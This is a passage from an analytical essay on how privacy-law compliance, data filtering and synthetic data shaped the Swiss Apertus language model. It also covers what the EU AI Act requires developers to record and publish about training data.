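Apertus is the most thorough attempt so far to build a large model on these terms. The first version, released in September 2025, has models of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. Its developers filtered the data in several ways, only some of which have to do with objections or privacy:

| Filter | What it removed or changed |
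|---|---|
| Opt-outs | About 8% of English text and 4% of text in other languages |
| Personal details | Email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, replaced with markers |
| Toxicity | The 5% of documents with the highest predicted toxicity in each of nine languages, except in text already selected as educational |
| Quality | About two-thirds of the web text in the main languages, and up to nine-tenths late in training |
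| Licenses | Fine-tuning datasets that bar commercial use or have unclear terms, among others |

The filter for personal details removes much less than the one OpenAI described to the Canadian regulators, which also hides private people's names. It would leave the teacher's pseudonym, her town and her illness in the corpus.

A change to the training method gives her more protection. The "Goldfish" method skips about 2% of tokens when training the model to predict the next one, choosing them by a fingerprint computed from the preceding 50 tokens. The same passage always has the same gaps, so the model never learns to predict those tokens, however often it sees the passage, and it tends to make mistakes when reciting it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted book passages in the training data up to 128 times, and the models reproduced them no better than passages they had never seen. The exceptions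 were famous texts such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, because copies online differ slightly in formatting, which puts the gaps in different places.

This is useful evidence for a developer who wants to show that a model doesn't retain people's posts. The model still learns from the other 98% of tokens, so its dispositions probably change little.

On tests of general language understanding, the larger Apertus model averaged 67.5%, about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at 67.3%. On factual knowledge it scored 58.9%, well behind Llama's 66.7%. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that one engineer at a company using Apertus estimated it was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Users of the model blame part of the gap on its restricted data. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that opt-outs explain little of the gap. Licenses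 may explain more, since removing fine-tuning data with unsuitable licenses cut the average score in one of the Apertus team's comparisons by 5.8%. The team also had less computing power than the largest companies and had not yet used reinforcement learning to improve mathematics and coding.

In the Apertus team's tests of behavior, its larger model scored 67.4% on social bias, where higher is better, compared with 72.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. In another test, it complied with 31.9% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for Llama and 10.6% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. These models differ in almost every way, so comparing their scores can't show what effect the filters had, which would require a second version of Apertus trained without them.

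In the comparison of fine-tuning data, the model scored somewhat higher after license filtering (0.518 instead of 0.486) on a test of whether it avoids repeating popular falsehoods. This is weak evidence that a compliance filter can affect behavior, but the filter concerned licenses, not personal data, and the test covers only a narrow part of a model's character. No study discussed here has compared the values of two models that differ only in whether their training data excluded material that people or websites had objected to.

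Filtering didn't remove ordinary prejudice. When journalists asked Apertus to describe someone who works in engineering, is single and plays video games, it described a 30-year-old man from Zurich. Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* reports that it described a cleaner with three children as a Puerto Rican woman named Maria Rodriguez. A few prompts are weak evidence of how often this happens, but nothing in the filters would have prevented it. Stereotypes are spread across novels, news and encyclopedias, and most of those texts were never opted out.

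### Whose writing leaves

The total share of text removed is a poor guide to the effect on a model's views, because exclusions remove almost all of some kinds of writing and none of others. Suppose a kind of writing makes up a share s of the corpus. If exclusions remove a fraction r of it and a fraction R of the whole corpus, its new share is s(1 − r)/(1 − R). For example, if exclusions remove 8% of the corpus, a kind of writing that nobody excludes could grow from 10% of the corpus to 10.9%. Support forums might be only 0.1% of the corpus, so removing all of them would hardly change its size, but the model would no longer learn from them.

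Fan and colleagues found that the websites that lost the most pages to opt-outs were mainly in news, science and technology, and health. The share of news and science in the corpus fell, and the share of personal blogs rose. Large publishers have lawyers and the knowledge to block a crawler, which individual bloggers often lack. Honoring robots.txt can therefore leave a corpus with a larger share of personal writing, even though the EDPB recommends this measure to protect personal data.

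The rest of this account is inference, because nobody has measured what the EDPB's other recommended exclusions would do to a model.

If developers leave out health forums, most of the remaining text about depression will come from clinics, charities, journalists and novelists, and from people who chose to publish under their own names. Many of them write about it without having had it, or after recovering. A model trained on this text might be quicker to suggest seeing a doctor but worse at recognizing when someone like the teacher mentions offhand that she is not coping. It might also be safer, since forums contain bad medical advice and sometimes encourage self-harm. The data would still include some ordinary people's accounts, such as stray remarks on gardening sites.

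Leaving out websites used mainly by minors would remove much of what children write to each other. The model would then learn about children largely from parents, teachers and young adult fiction. Its answers might sound more patronizing to a fifteen-year-old, though a parent might find them more responsible.

Political opinions and religious beliefs are special category data, so a cautious developer would exclude forums devoted to them too. Politicians, columnists and clergy have manifestly made their views public, so their writing could stay. The training data would then show politics as professionals argue about it, with fewer of the mixed and inconsistent opinions that most voters hold. The EDPB's advice on accuracy recommends scraping official, trustworthy and maintained sources where possible, such as a government registry. That makes sense for facts about people, but applying it to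 the whole corpus would similarly give more weight to how institutions describe the world.

Individual objections filter the data differently, because the people who object are unlikely to be typical. In a made-up example, 10% of a social network's users strongly distrust AI companies, and 5% of all users, including 20% of the distrustful ones, object to training. The distrustful group's share of the remaining users then falls from 10% to 8.4%. That shift is small for pretraining but could matter more in fine-tuning on chats, where the data comes from people who trust the company or never looked at the training setting. Liu and colleagues found that models exaggerated imbalances between groups in their fine-tuning data, though that data was survey answers rather than chats.

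Developers' own quality filters may well remove more than compliance does. The Apertus team's opt-out filter removed 8% of English text, while its quality filters discarded most of what was available, favoring structured and educational pages. Those filters would probably have discarded a post about feeling low since the winter, whatever the law required. Fan and colleagues' results also reveal little about forums, because the dataset they started with, FineWeb-Edu, had already been selected for educational value.

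But a targeted exclusion can matter even when it removes a modest amount of text. The writing about AI that Tice and colleagues flagged made up about the same share of their corpus as the opted-out websites did of FineWeb-Edu. Removing most of it noticeably changed their model's choices, because they tested the model on the same subject. A fair test of the legal exclusions would also focus on the subject of the removed text. Researchers could train one model with health forums and one without, give both the same fine-tuning, and compare their answers to messages from people in distress, like the teacher's.

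### What the rule does not touch

Even if every exclusion worked perfectly, purpose limitation would barely affect several of the ways developers can shape a model. One is to use text that isn't personal data. The EDPB says that when a dataset mixes personal and other data, the law applies to the processing of the personal part.

A written statement of principles contains no personal data either, and it can shape behavior directly. The Apertus team wrote a charter of 11 articles based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. They asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Of the non-neutral responses, 97.3% were in favor, though few people would disagree with principles such as preventing harm and writing clearly.

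To train the charter into the model, the team first used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to select prompts that people answer differently depending on their ideology. Prompts added from other datasets brought the total to 72,698. Several models then wrote answers, and Qwen3-32B rated each answer against the charter on a scale from 1 to 9. The team trained Apertus to favor answers with higher ratings. Personal data could enter this process only through the prompts, some of which users of other chatbots had written. The instruction about what to value came from the charter and from how Qwen applied it.

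Developers can also get ratings from paid annotators. These ratings are personal data about the annotators, so the GDPR applies, but a developer can state the purpose when it hires them and usually has no change of purpose to justify later. The developer also chooses whom to hire and what instructions to give them, which can affect the ratings because people disagree even about simple classifications. When volunteers from the two Swiss universities judged whether 800 prompts were ideologically controversial, they were unanimous on only 52%.

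The developer can also train on answers from earlier models. For its controversial prompts, the Apertus team used answers from five Llama and Qwen models as well as from Apertus itself. For other prompts, it also used a ready-made reward model built on Llama. Llama and Qwen are open-weight models, meaning that their developers release the weights but not the training data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues criticize such models for allegedly using large amounts of text without regard to its owners' rights. So although the Apertus team respects websites' objections in pretraining, some of the answers it later trains on may come from models whose developers did not.

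The Apertus team removed brand names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" from its fine-tuning data, partly so that the model would not adopt other models' style. Subliminal learning gives some reason to doubt that deleting visible references is enough.

Compliance also didn't keep real conversations out of the Apertus fine-tuning mixture, which includes about 299,000 examples from WildChat, roughly 7% of the total. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, training on WildChat quickly made a model more neutral on immigration. The dataset's license passed the Apertus team's filter, but permission to copy a dataset doesn't establish that the people in it could expect this use.

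### How synthetic data shifts influence to the developer

*EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EDPB repeats its advice on synthetic data in a four-page summary of the draft, published in October 2026, as one of six steps to collect less data. The advice is sensible for privacy, but following it also changes who decides what the model learns.

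A developer who trains a model on a support forum chooses the forum but not the attitudes in it, which come from thousands of members whom nobody selected for their views. Some are patient, some are sarcastic, and a few tell newcomers to ignore their doctors. If the developer replaces the forum with synthetic conversations, it has to decide who the characters are, what a good reply looks like and which model will write the replies, and it then discards the ones it doesn't like. A product team might decide in an afternoon that every reply should be cheerful, or should never criticize an employer.

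In pretraining experiments, Tice and colleagues changed a model's choices substantially with a small share of synthetic documents, which suggests how strong this control could be. A developer with other aims could presumably use the same method to make a model more deferential, or more likely to favor the company's products. Purpose limitation would hardly restrict this, because the documents need not be about any real person.

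The effect is easy to overstate, since developers can already override much of what a model learned from the public by fine-tuning it. The public's influence was never democratic either, because people who post a lot count for more and nobody voted on the result. A careful developer could also use synthetic text to represent people who rarely write online, such as the very old.

Nevertheless, the advice to use synthetic data reduces one of the few influences on a model that its developer didn't design. If many developers generate their data with the same few models, the companies behind those models also gain influence over everyone else's models. A regulator that recommends synthetic data for privacy could reasonably ask developers to publish the instructions they used to generate it, but purpose limitation provides no basis for that request when the data aren't personal.

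### What the AI Act requires developers to record and publish

The EU's AI Act regulates training data more directly. Article 10 covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and education. Article 10(2)(b) requires the developer's data governance to cover where the data came from and, for personal data, "the original purpose of the data collection".

In that phrase, "original" most naturally refers to the reason someone first collected the data, which the reset reading of the GDPR sets aside. A company that trained a hiring tool on the teacher's forum would have to record that the forum collected posts for mutual support. The provision doesn't prohibit this use, but an inspector could compare the record with the system's purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want something similar for all training data, but they would also limit what the model may then do.

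This record would reveal little about a model's dispositions by itself. An inspector might learn that a hiring tool was trained on messages from a dating site and suspect that it had picked up attitudes unsuited to judging applicants, but would still have to test it. Other parts of Article 10(2) address dispositions more directly, because they require developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them. These duties apply whether or not the data are personal. But a general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk merely because millions of people ask it for advice, so Article 10 doesn't apply to most of the models discussed here.

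Article 53(1)(d) does apply to general-purpose models. The developer must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, following an official template. The summary covers all kinds of content, including books, licensed archives, users' data and synthetic text. It could show that a model was trained mostly on news sites, or that its developer relied heavily on synthetic data. A researcher could use it to hypothesize about a model's leanings, and the teacher might learn that a developer had scraped her forum.

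It gives neither of them a way to change the result. A summary would also fail to capture the small datasets that can matter most in fine-tuning. A developer could accurately describe the 164 examples that overturned the charter in Baines and colleagues' experiment as "synthetic business scenarios" without revealing which values they favored.

The Apertus team followed the Act's template for its first release but went much further, publishing its charter, its training recipe, and the means to reconstruct the data. AI Singapore, which built a Southeast Asian model on Apertus, told Ibrahim that knowing exactly what data went into a model matters for research. With that knowledge, an outside group with enough computing power could also train the missing comparison model, a version of Apertus that ignores every objection, and test whether honoring the objections changed the model's values.
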